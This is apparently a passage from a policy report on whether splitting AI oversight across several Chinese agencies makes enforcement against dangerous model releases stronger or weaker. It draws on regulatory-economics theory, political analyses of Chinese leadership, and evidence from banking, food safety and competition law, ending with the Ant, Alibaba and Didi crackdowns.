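Freeman and Rossi accept that divided authority causes waste, inconsistency and gaps, but they would keep the agencies separate and make them work together. They doubt that mergers do much good. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States combined parts of the government that had been spread across more than forty agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, but disputes over who handled drug trafficking continued. In *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (2012), a report for a federal advisory body, Freeman and Rossi also decline to oppose all fragmentation. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* supports part of their reasoning by treating overlap and coordination as separate choices, so a government can add one without removing the other.

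The mildest of their tools is a duty to consult, which can be weak or strong:

- American pesticide law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consult other agencies about registering a product, but does not require it to.
- Before issuing pesticide regulations, the EPA must seek the views of the agriculture and health secretaries. If they respond in time, it must publish their comments and its reply.
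- The federal energy regulator must ask other agencies for recommendations before it licenses a hydropower dam. It may reject one only if following it would conflict with the law, and it has to publish findings to support that conclusion.
- The interior secretary needs the EPA's agreement before issuing rules on the disposal of coal mining waste.

The last of these brings back the problem of joint consent. The hydropower rule looks like a better model for AI. An agency deciding whether to allow a release would have to follow a testing institute's recommendation unless it publicly justified rejecting it. The testers would have real influence but could not block a decision indefinitely.

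Agencies can also sign formal agreements about who does what. These are common in the United States, but courts generally cannot enforce them, and an unhappy agency can stop cooperating. In 2005, Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement the following year, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009, after months of negotiation, nine agencies signed a new agreement that set deadlines, created a single shared record and made it clearer which agency would lead. Freeman and Rossi conclude that such agreements may need a central coordinator to work.

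Joint rules bind agencies more tightly. The EPA and the federal highway safety agency wrote a joint rule in 2009 and 2010 that set greenhouse gas and fuel economy standards for new cars. Their staff formed joint technical teams and pooled data, and the safety agency improved its model using the EPA's research. But each agency kept its own model, so they still had two ways of estimating what the standards would cost. Joint rules made up only 3.9% of American federal rules in 2010. Chinese agencies issue many of their AI rules jointly, but their signatures don't show that they shared technical work as the two American agencies did.

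Freeman and Rossi want agencies to share information. This conflicts somewhat with the argument about collusion, because Laffont's model depends on regulators not knowing what the others have found. A government could reconcile the two by making each agency record its findings before it sees anyone else's. The agencies could then compare results, and none could quietly change its own to suit the developer.

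### A second opinion on what a model can do

AI oversight in China already meets some of the conditions under which several regulators could be safer than one. The agencies have different missions, and several can each put pressure on a developer without the others. But their powers do not all cover the same releases, so fewer agencies can substitute for one another than their number suggests.

Independent testing is harder to find. Apart from the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the intelligence service, most agencies would have to rely on other bodies' test results. If four agencies all rely on one institute that detects 30% of dangerous models, together they can stop at most 30%. The United States has a similar weakness because it has many agencies but only one main testing body.

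China's closest equivalents to the two regulators in Laffont's model may be CNCERT, the internet regulator's cyber emergency response centre, and CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. To provide separate evidence about the same AI system, both would need access to it before release, the computing power to test it properly, and enough freedom from shared standards to design their own tests. They would also need a reason to report bad news. In Laffont's model, the government pays regulators for finding what the firm wants to hide. But CAICT's ministry promotes AI, so the institute may expect little reward for delaying one of the industry's most important releases.

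## The case that political leaders matter more than the division of agencies

Some scholars think that what China's leaders want matters more than how they divide power among agencies. On this view, regulators act against technology companies when the leaders want them to, and hold back when the leaders want growth. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, has developed the most detailed version, notably in *High Wire* (2024), a book on how China regulates its big technology firms.

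Zhang describes a system marked by hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Political leaders are at the top of the hierarchy, with regulators, firms and the public below. Officials answer to the leaders and watch them for signals. Zhang explained to Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that regulators therefore tend to do either very little or too much. An official who restrains an industry that the leaders favour takes a risk for little reward, but once the leaders clearly want a crackdown, officials risk more by looking half-hearted.

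This makes policy volatile. For years, regulators did little to restrain China's consumer internet companies. Then, in late 2020, the leaders' attitude changed, and regulators of banking, competition, data and education all acted against the industry. The campaign included a record fine for Alibaba and an investigation of Didi. The government eased off after about 18 months.

The results are fragile because each swing comes late. Zhang thinks the regulators had genuine concerns, but years of inaction had let the problems grow, and the sudden response frightened investors. Leaders were slow to notice the damage because bad news tends to get lost or distorted before it reaches them.

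The crackdown is good evidence for Zhang's view. If agencies with separate mandates could all crack down so quickly, their division probably wasn't the main reason they had done so little before. But division may have made the crackdown harsher, since each agency had its own powers and needed to prove its loyalty.

### Leniency towards AI

Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies this reasoning to China's generative AI regulation of July 2023. Chinese lawyers have a saying that law decides small cases and politics decides major ones. Zhang argues that the regulation mainly showed investors, officials and judges that the leaders wanted the industry to grow.

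The changes between the April draft and the final text support this reading. The draft required providers to ensure that AI-generated content was true and accurate, and gave them three months to retrain a model that produced illegal content. The final version required only appropriate measures and dropped the deadline. It also exempted systems that a developer does not offer to the Chinese public, so the regulation would not cover a lab that built a model with strong hacking abilities and used it only internally.

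Enforcement was lenient too. Zhang found in early 2024 that nobody had yet used China's AI laws to hold a Chinese AI firm liable for an infringement. Lawyers said many firms no longer needed a licence before launching a service and could instead file their security assessment with a local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The government had several reasons to be lenient. The economy was in a slump, American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips, and the state invested in AI companies, supplied them with data and was one of their main customers.

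Zhang makes an exception for political content, which the government continued to control strictly. Leaders' priorities could therefore explain why China has built much stronger controls on content than on capabilities.

However, Zhang's argument relies on divided authority more than it may seem to. The science ministry, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) counterbalanced the CAC, and negotiations among the agencies produced the softer text. Zhang thinks investors could believe the signal because seven agencies had agreed to it. If so, bargaining between agencies helped produce the policy that the leaders then supported.

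### Cycles of control and growth

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy can bear the cost, and loosen it when China seems to be falling behind.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy | Leading agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
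| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in places | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Technology crackdown; rules on algorithms and deepfakes | CAC |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules | CAC and NDRC |
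| From early 2025 | Confident, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Unsettled | Unclear |

Singer and Sheehan say that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, but their own figures fit this less neatly than they suggest. Growth was healthy in the first period, when leaders thought China was behind and left the industry alone. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth was at its lowest point in the first two periods. Technological confidence alone explains the first three periods about as well as the two factors together, though three periods are a small sample for a theory.

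The period since 2025 is a better test because the two factors now point in opposite directions. There have been signs of tighter control. The government issued rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of the company's staff reportedly handed in their passports. But growth is still a priority. In November 2026, NDRC officials said China would deepen its "AI Plus" initiative during the current five-year plan (2026–30) to create new sources of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). The leaders seem to want both control and growth, which neither factor alone would have predicted.

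The table also shows that the leading agency changed along with the policy. Leaders turned to the science ministry when they wanted research, and the CAC gained power when they wanted control. It is hard to say whether leaders or the division of authority matters more, because leaders partly decide which agencies have power.

### The NDRC's unpublished role

The NDRC's rise shows how leaders can change enforcement without changing any agency's legal powers. Sheehan believes that its coordinating role came out of leaders' wider reassessment, after ChatGPT, of the balance between controlling technology companies and encouraging them. They never made the role formal or public. He has heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a working group on coordination, but he cannot confirm this and does not know how well the coordination works.

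In a better-documented method, described by Singer and Sheehan, the NDRC evaluates new regulations for their economic effects, particularly on business confidence. A strict safety rule from the CAC might therefore have to pass an economic test before it reached any firm.

The commission has since become more visible. In July 2026, it released an international plan for AI cooperation that covers computing power, open-source sharing and safety governance, according to Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). A coordinator with the leaders' backing might settle a dispute over a dangerous model faster than several ministries bargaining as equals. But the NDRC's main job is economic planning, so it may favour releasing the model.

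### AI as a security matter

Leaders may put security above growth. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that Beijing increasingly treats AI as a matter of national security, and that this has brought AI under vertical Party control. He still sees the decentralised bargaining of fragmented authoritarianism where growth and market incentives dominate. But when the Party considers a technology strategically vital, it compels ministries, companies and research institutes to follow its lead.

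Bartley's main example is computer chips. China aimed to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025, but made an estimated 30% in 2024. Local governments had put the economic benefits of AI ahead of Beijing's security aims. Central coordination became much stronger from 2022, as American export controls cut off foreign supplies and planners realised that the bottom-up approach was not meeting their goals.

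If leaders came to see hacking ability in the same way, they might order the reluctant ministries to agree, which would largely remove the problem of joint consent. But Bartley writes mainly about developing AI, and his evidence concerns Beijing's relations with local governments more than relations between ministries. Investing heavily in chip factories is also quite different from stopping a successful company from releasing its best model. Bartley proposes a hybrid of central control and fragmentation, because friction between Chinese institutions persists. In July 2025, Xi was still publicly criticising local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries, which suggests that Beijing's control over them was limited.

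### Firms and public opinion

Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, object to explaining Chinese AI policy by the wishes of the state alone. They complain that scholars trace everything China does back to the Communist Party's survival. This explanation is flexible enough to fit almost any evidence. When a policy helps the economy, scholars say the Party needs growth to stay legitimate, and when it improves people's lives, they say the Party needs social harmony.

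Chen and Xu studied online child protection and content regulation, using laws, policy papers, industry documents and company rules. They conclude that companies and society help produce both the rules and the tools for applying them. Yu (2026) reaches a similar view in *China's Approach to AI*, describing a system of "managed pluralism" in which the state sets the conditions under which firms and local governments compete.

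The drafting of China's generative AI regulation is some evidence against the view that political leaders matter most. Chinese scholars held roundtables and suggested specific changes to the draft, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final text reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2023) also rejects the idea that China's AI rules are meaningless because Xi and the Party can ignore them. But the regulation shows only that outsiders can influence a rule when leaders are open to changing it. Baidu's lobbying might have failed in 2021, when leaders felt confident enough to damage whole industries.

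Public concern can also prompt action. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan argues in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that Chinese regulators step in when a technology begins to cause tangible social problems. Officials are well placed to notice such problems because, as Sheehan points out in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, a state that censors so tightly also learns a great deal about what makes people angry or afraid. This probably works better for lost jobs or addictive apps than for dangerous capabilities, because few people will complain online about a model's ability to hack into power stations until someone has used it.

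### The arithmetic of a political veto

The earlier example had four agencies, each able to stop a dangerous release on its own with probability 0.3. Together they stopped about 76% of dangerous releases. Now suppose that leaders who want growth forbid any action half the time, whatever the danger. The probability that at least one agency acts falls to

0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single fault disables all the backups at once. Adding agencies has limited value here, as it does with a shared blind spot. Eight agencies would raise the figure to only 0.47, and no number of agencies would raise it above 0.5. If the leaders forbade action only a quarter of the time, the figure for the original four agencies would be 0.57.

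The division of authority still matters, because it determines how close enforcement comes to the limit that political leaders set. With the same political veto, a single agency would stop only 15% of dangerous releases, and four agencies that all had to consent, each with probability 0.8, would stop about 20%. Giving the agencies independent powers would roughly double that 20%.

The real figure could be higher or lower than 0.38. Leaders might lift the veto for the most alarming models, which would help. But they might also give the most valuable models the strongest protection, and those could well be the ones with the most dangerous abilities. The calculation also leaves out direct orders. If Xi personally told the CAC to stop a release, the number of other agencies that could have stopped it would hardly matter. That number matters most when the leaders have given no instruction either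 way.

### Limits on attention and information

Leaders probably give no instructions about most models. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), Xi went nearly seven years between major interventions on AI, the later one in April 2025. In between, Chinese agencies issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Other senior leaders were involved, but someone still had to notice the problems, draft the rules and register the companies. Officials cannot work out which model to stop from reading broad statements, such as Xi's call in July 2026 for human wisdom to guide AI.

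Leaders also depend on others to tell them what a model can do. Singer and Sheehan think China's leaders were surprised by ChatGPT in 2022 and then by the success of Chinese developers in early 2025. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that Chinese officials tried and failed to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities.

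This gives agencies power over leaders as well as the reverse. If an industry ministry tells leaders that a model is safe, they may allow a release that they would have stopped had they known more. Relevant information would be harder to hide from them if several agencies reported separately. Zhang expects the government to respond decisively once a danger is clear, but warns that this may be too late to reverse the harm.

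### Measuring what leaders want

Chen and Xu's complaint about flexible explanations applies here too. If a regulator punishes a firm, one can say the leaders wanted control, and if it does nothing, one can say they wanted growth. To avoid arguing in a circle, a researcher has to find out what the leaders wanted before looking at what the regulators did.

The generative AI regulation is one such case. The CAC published its strict draft on 11 April 2023. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that later that month a group of China's most senior policymakers signalled a new interest in general-purpose AI. The softer final text followed in July. The leaders' signal came before the softening, as the theory requires, but companies and scholars were also pressing for a softer text during those months.

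Most cases will be harder to judge because Chinese leaders often call for development and security in the same document, so a researcher can find a quotation to explain almost any outcome. Researchers would do better to track changes in emphasis over time, or to use the economic and technological indicators in Singer and Sheehan's study. They could then compare agencies that received the same signal but had different powers. If those agencies behaved differently, the leaders' wishes could not be the whole explanation.

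In 2024, Zhang made a testable forecast that China's AI regulation would stay very lax "until something really bad happened". Since then, China has made ethics reviews of AI mandatory and proposed export controls on language models, apparently without a major AI disaster at home. Zhang could reply that new rules do not prove strict enforcement, or that Mythos was alarming enough to count as the bad event. The evidence against her view would be clearer if a Chinese agency blocked a leading company's model because of its hacking ability while the leadership was still putting growth first.

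## Do split regulators enforce less? Evidence from banking, competition law and food safety

AI regulators have handled too few cases to test any of these arguments, so the best evidence comes from older industries. American banking is especially useful because two sets of officials apply the same rules to the same banks.

### Two supervisors for the same banks

In the United States, a bank with a state charter answers both to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It is usually hard to compare how strict two supervisors are, because banks choose their charters and a weak bank may seek a lenient supervisor. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, as its existing regulators grew more critical of its property appraisals and riskier loans.

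A 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork made a fairer comparison possible. It let state and federal examiners take turns with banks in good condition, switching every 12 or 18 months on a schedule that does not depend on how a bank is doing. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two sets of examiners gave 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010.

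Examiners rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did. Because a bank's rating rarely changes, even this small gap is about a third of a standard deviation in a single bank's ratings over time. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners partly reversed this effect, making 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement.

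Banks also reported more bad loans, slightly more capital and lower profits after a federal examination, although their lending grew as fast as before. Some began adjusting their accounts about six months before the federal examiners arrived, so the real difference in strictness may be larger than it appears from the ratings.

Leniency seems to have done harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation larger was 40% more likely to fall later to a rating of 4 or 5. Agarwal and colleagues think lenient examiners delayed corrective action. They can't prove that leniency caused the failures, because lenient examiners weren't assigned to states at random.

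State examiners often reversed federal examiners' conclusions. This is hard to reconcile with one defence of the rotation, which is that it saves money by putting a quick state check between thorough federal ones. State examiners were also most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most needed careful examination.

The local economy was the most important reason for leniency that Agarwal and colleagues found. A rise of one standard deviation in local unemployment widened the gap between state and federal regulators by about 50%. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The study found no sign of corruption. Lenient states sent fewer examiners on to jobs in private finance, which is evidence against the idea that examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by banks. Dividing regulators to make bribery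 harder would have done little to stop them from protecting local jobs.

Before supervisors began taking turns, state and federal supervisors both oversaw each bank in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues also tested the effect of this switch by comparing banks in the two years before and after it, using similar national banks and thrifts (savings institutions) whose supervision had not changed as a control group. Alternation led to more lenient ratings, and the banks held slightly less equity.

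This supports the case for overlap, since two supervisors were stricter together than when they alternated. However, the change also meant that the tougher federal examiners visited half as often. A single federal supervisor that visited every year might have been just as strict, so the result doesn't show that the state examinations added anything.

Large bank failures are harder to interpret. Washington Mutual was the sixth-largest bank in the United States, with about $300 billion in assets, when it collapsed in 2008. A congressional investigation put much of the blame on delayed action and inconsistent oversight by the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC. In SIEPR's *Fixing the Fracture* (2025), Amit Seru, a co-author of the rotation study, makes a similar criticism of the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, which failed in 2023. The criticism may be fair, but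 the rotation excludes Federal Reserve member banks with $10 billion or more in assets. Silicon Valley Bank was a member with about $209 billion, so its failure is poor evidence about the effects of rotation.

### Moving advisers to weaker regulators

The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, created a second natural experiment by moving investment advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state regulators. The move took effect in January 2012 and did not change the advisers' legal duties. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared 2,089 firms that moved with 4,683 that stayed under the SEC.

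Misconduct is hard to observe directly, so they counted client complaints. In an average year, about 1.07% of the individual advisers in the sample received at least one. After the move, the rate at transferred firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the firms that stayed, or 30–40% of the average. Complaints alleging damages of $100,000 or more rose by 55% of their average rate. More clients accused advisers of breaching the duty to put clients' interests first, but allegations of fraud did not clearly rise, so the typical problem seems to have been careless or self-interested advice.

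More complaints do not necessarily mean more misconduct, because a change of regulator may also change the chance of detecting it, as Reuter (2018) points out in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*. If better state oversight had simply exposed more misconduct, complaints should have risen most in states with strong regulators. Instead, Charoenwong and colleagues found that complaints rose most where regulators had fewer staff, slower budget growth or lower salaries, and at firms far from the regulator. Disciplinary action did not clearly increase, and there is weak evidence that regulators became less likely to follow up a complaint.

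The study is better evidence about capacity than about division, because each firm swapped one main regulator for another. But about 87% of the individual advisers were also registered as brokers, so a second regulator, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body FINRA, supervised them throughout. Complaints still rose. FINRA supervised these people as brokers, under a looser standard of conduct than the one for advisers. A second regulator is a poor backup if it isn't responsible for the duty that the first has stopped enforcing.

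### What fragmentation costs firms

Unlike the two studies above, *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) compares American companies in industries that have many regulators with those in industries that have few. It uses the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, in which agencies publish proposed rules, final rules, and notices of hearings and enforcement actions. A text-analysis program sorted the journal's contents from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics.

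If *w*ₐ is the share of the words on topic *i* that agency *a* wrote in a given year, the topic's fragmentation is

*F*ᵢ = 1 − Σ *w*ₐ².

A topic that belongs to a single agency scores 0, and one split equally among four agencies scores 0.75. If the SEC wrote 5% of the words on a topic and the Federal Reserve 95%, the score would be about 0.1. Average scores ranged from 0.34 for investment companies to 0.95 for freedom of information.

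The next step is to find out which topics matter to each company. The same program measures *P*ᵢ, the share of the company's annual report that deals with topic *i*. The company's exposure to fragmentation is then

Σ *P*ᵢ*F*ᵢ.

A company that devoted 60% of its report to a topic scoring 0.9 and 40% to a topic scoring 0.4 would have an exposure of 0.7. The estimates compare companies in the same industry and year, and control for the amount of regulation and the number of topics each company deals with.

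The 2022 version of the study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues gives the following changes in the year after a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's exposure:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs relative to assets | Up 3.8% of a standard deviation |
| Productivity | Down 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down 4.7–5.0% of a standard deviation |
| Newly listed competitors | Down 0.67 |
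| Competitors leaving the industry | Up 8.6% |
| Total competitors | Down 6.1 (the median company has 26) |

The effects on costs and profits are small, but the effects on competition look larger. The published version adds that small firms become more likely to leave.

Several agencies can burden a company by duplicating or contradicting one another. Two agencies might both want a report on the same pollution, which is redundant but manageable. It is worse if one wants metric units and the other imperial, or if the company can't tell whose rule applies. To separate the two effects, Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at topics on which agencies mostly publish documents together, since agencies that write a rule jointly are unlikely to contradict each other. Fragmentation did less damage to companies that dealt mainly with these topics, and the researchers concluded that inconsistency matters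 more than redundancy.

The figures in the 2022 version seem to support a weaker conclusion. The effect of fragmentation on overhead costs fell by about a fifth, from 0.545 to 0.432, for companies concerned mainly with jointly written topics. Joint authorship is only a rough sign of consistency, so inconsistency could account for more than a fifth of the effect, but coordinating AI rules across agencies is unlikely to eliminate the burden on developers.

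These findings measure the burden on firms, not the strictness of enforcement. Overhead costs might rise because several agencies are catching more violations, or because firms have to submit the same paperwork to each agency. The study does not count accidents, violations or harm to the public. Fragmentation can also rise when regulation is getting weaker. After the 2016 election, regulation of energy conservation and endangered species became more fragmented, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues link to funding cuts at the main agencies responsible.

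Two of the findings do bear on enforcement. Companies more exposed to fragmentation spent less on lobbying, probably because they were less sure which agency to lobby. This fits the argument that several regulators are harder to influence than one. Officials were also more likely to be promoted when their agency expanded into topics outside its core expertise, according to a 2026 summary of the study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues. If the same is true in AI, agencies will keep claiming authority over parts of the subject whether or not their staff understand it.

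### Whether fragmentation favours large firms

Fragmentation probably favours large incumbents, because much of the cost of dealing with another agency is the same whatever a company's size. If four agencies each required a separate safety report on a new model, at $2 million per report, a developer would pay $8 million. That is less than 1% of annual spending for a company that spends billions of dollars a year, but a fifth of the cash of a start-up with $40 million.

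In related work on regulation in general, *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards) finds that small firms seem to have more trouble than large ones when the number of rules in their industry grows. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) finds that compliance cost the average American firm a modest 1.34% to 3.33% of its wage bill in 2002–14.

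The effect on enforcement is less clear. A regulator can watch five developers more closely than fifty. But if fragmentation drives out the smaller ones, the government will depend more on those that remain, and may be less willing to punish them.

### Food safety in China

China has tried both divided and merged regulation in the same industry. From 2004, it divided food safety regulation by stage of production. The agriculture ministry was responsible for farms, the quality inspection agency for factories, the commerce and industry administration for shops and markets, and the health authorities for restaurants. The system was supposed to avoid overlap by giving each stage one regulator.

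China divided food safety among several agencies, and none was clearly in charge of the collection stations that bought milk from small farmers and sold it to dairy companies. Some suppliers watered down the milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical that is rich in nitrogen. The standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, so the diluted milk passed. In 2008, nearly 300,000 infants fell ill and at least six died. The government then made the agriculture authorities responsible for the stations.

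Divided authority was only part of the problem. The quality inspection agency had full authority over the dairy company Sanlu's factories, but it had exempted Sanlu's milk powder from routine inspections as a reward for past quality. Sanlu told the city government of Shijiazhuang about the contamination on 2 August 2008, just before the Beijing Olympics, and the city waited more than a month to inform the province. A merged national regulator could have made both mistakes. Inspectors had also not been looking for melamine. When they started testing for it in September, they quickly found it in the products of 22 of the 109 infant formula producers they tested.

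The reorganisation was slow. The Food Safety Law of 2009 kept the division by stage, and in 2010 the government added a high-level commission to coordinate the agencies. In 2013 it put factories, shops and restaurants under a single food and drug regulator, which it merged into the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) in 2018. The agriculture ministry was still responsible for farms after the merger, and the health authorities still assessed risks.

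It is hard to tell how much the mergers helped, because China also toughened its penalties in 2015, its food companies grew larger and more sophisticated over the same years, and no region kept the old system for comparison. The mergers didn't remove every gap in oversight. In July 2024, Beijing News reported that tanker lorries had carried fuel and then cooking oil without being cleaned in between. Neither the main food regulator nor the other agencies had clear responsibility for transport, and the government had to set up a joint investigation by several of them.

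### Competition law and the Qualcomm fine

China's competition law, which took effect in 2008, also began with divided enforcement. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) reviewed mergers, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) handled price-related violations, and the State Administration for Industry and Commerce handled violations that did not involve prices. The division between price and non-price violations was awkward, because a dominant company may overcharge its customers and force them to buy unwanted products in the same deal.

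Yet this system produced one of the strongest penalties China has imposed on a technology company. In February 2015, after investigating for about 14 months, the NDRC fined the American chip designer Qualcomm 6.088 billion yuan (about $975 million) for abusing its dominance in mobile phone patents. The fine was 8% of Qualcomm's 2013 sales in China. SAMR's 2021 fine on Alibaba was three times as large in yuan, but only 4% of the company's domestic sales.

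Qualcomm also agreed to calculate its royalties on 65% of the price of a phone sold in China instead of the full price, and to stop bundling its essential wireless patents with others. It did not contest the NDRC's decision. Because the NDRC had independent powers, it could take the case from investigation to remedy without the agreement of the other two agencies.

Qualcomm was a convenient target, though, because it was foreign and Chinese phone makers wanted lower royalties. An economic planning agency had strong reasons to act, and no Chinese ministry had a strong reason to defend the company.

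An earlier case went differently. In November 2011, state television revealed that the NDRC was investigating the state-owned operators China Telecom and China Unicom over the prices they charged competitors for broadband access. Newspapers overseen by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms, attacked the report. The operators promised to improve their networks and cut prices, and the NDRC never announced a fine. It is impossible to know whether MIIT's opposition spared them a fine, since state ownership alone might have been enough. But the outcome is close to what the theory of the sympathetic ministry predicts, and it occurred even though the NDRC did not formally need MIIT's consent.

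SAMR took over all three agencies' competition work in 2018, but the major cases against China's internet companies only began in late 2020, when the leadership's attitude changed. This delay suggests that division had not been the main obstacle to action. The merger does not seem to have started the campaign, though it may have made it easier to run.

### What carries over to AI

Regulators without skilled staff enforce less, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. It appears in both American financial studies, even though the work there was far better understood than testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities. Good testers are scarce, and a government that spread twenty of them across four agencies might end up with no team able to do the job. It could instead keep them together and let all four agencies act on their results, but every agency would then miss whatever the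 team missed. That can be serious, as in the melamine case, where a large inspection system missed a common poison until someone thought to test for it.

Regulators' protectiveness towards local firms probably also carries over to AI, and may be worse there. State bank examiners were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger than average. Leading AI developers are few and economically important, and some of their regulators must also promote them. This is a reason to give at least one agency with no stake in the industry's growth the power to stop a release.

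The banking evidence is less useful for predicting how far agencies will disagree. Bank examiners shared a rating scale and decades of practice, and still differed most where the scale left room for judgement. Rules on dangerous capabilities are new and leave much more to judgement. A common scale for test results would let outsiders see which agencies were lenient, but researchers would struggle to measure the difference. Agarwal and colleagues could detect a gap of less than a tenth of a point because they had about 45,000 ratings, whereas a national AI regulator may examine only a few dozen advanced models a year.

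Mistakes are also harder to correct in AI than in banking. If a lenient examiner overlooks a bank's bad loans, a stricter one may find them a year later, at some cost but often in time. An open-weight release is permanent, so if agencies took turns, a developer would have an obvious reason to publish during the lenient agency's turn. Agarwal and colleagues recommend "tripwires" that would let a more distant regulator step in when the economy is weak or the bank is large. For AI, the tripwire could be a score above a set level on a hacking test, which would automatically give a second agency the right to examine the model before release, whether or not the first agency wanted help.

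## Can China's divided bureaucracy punish powerful technology firms?

Chinese agencies have punished powerful technology firms, sometimes within days of deciding to act. Between late 2020 and early 2022 they halted what would have been the world's largest share offering, fined Alibaba a record sum and removed the country's main ride-hailing app from app stores. In 2026 they made Meta give up an AI company it had already bought. It is less clear why they acted when they did, or whether divided authority helped or hindered them.

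### Ant and Alibaba

Ant Group runs the payment app Alipay and built a lending business on top of it. By June 2020 it had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans, but only about 2% of them were on its own balance sheet, so banks and investors carried nearly all the risk. No single agency oversaw this business. The central bank supervised payments, the banking regulator supervised the banks that funded the loans, and local governments licensed Ant's small-loan companies. The securities regulator cleared Ant's share offering in October 2020.

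On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant and had co-founded Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. On 2 November the central bank, the banking regulator, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange administration jointly summoned Ma and two Ant executives. That day the central bank and the banking regulator also published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the offering. Ant had expected to raise at least $34 billion.

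The next target was Alibaba, which the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the competition regulator, raided on 24 December 2020. SAMR objected to Alibaba stopping merchants on its platforms from also selling through competitors such as JD.com. On 10 April 2021 it ordered Alibaba to end this restriction and fined it 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) under the Anti-Monopoly Law, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021).

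The Alibaba case took 107 days, compared with about 14 months for the Qualcomm case, partly because Alibaba cooperated. SAMR presented its objections on 6 April and issued the fine four days later because Alibaba had waived its right to comment, mount a defence or ask for a hearing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. Alibaba also had to confirm its compliance for the next three years. The law firm Slaughter and May says this was the first time SAMR had published a letter of "administrative guidance" alongside a fine.

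The financial regulators took much longer with Ant. In April 2021 Ant agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and his voting rights fell from more than 50% to about 6%. In July 2023 the financial regulators announced fines and confiscations of 7.12 billion yuan (just under $1 billion) for breaking rules on consumer protection, payments, money laundering and other matters. The next day Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its expected value in 2020. The regulators did not cause all of that fall, but losing the listing and rebuilding its lending business probably cost Ant far more than the fine.

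### Didi

The ride-hailing company Didi listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021 and raised about $4.4 billion. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a review under the Cybersecurity Review Measures and barred Didi from signing up new users. App stores removed Didi's main app on the CAC's orders on 4 July and had taken down 26 Didi apps by the end of the month, according to the South China Morning Post.

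On 16 July officials from seven agencies began an on-site inspection of Didi. The CAC led it, joined by the police, state security, natural resources and transport ministries, the tax administration and SAMR. The mix made some sense, since Didi held detailed maps as well as records of where millions of people travelled.

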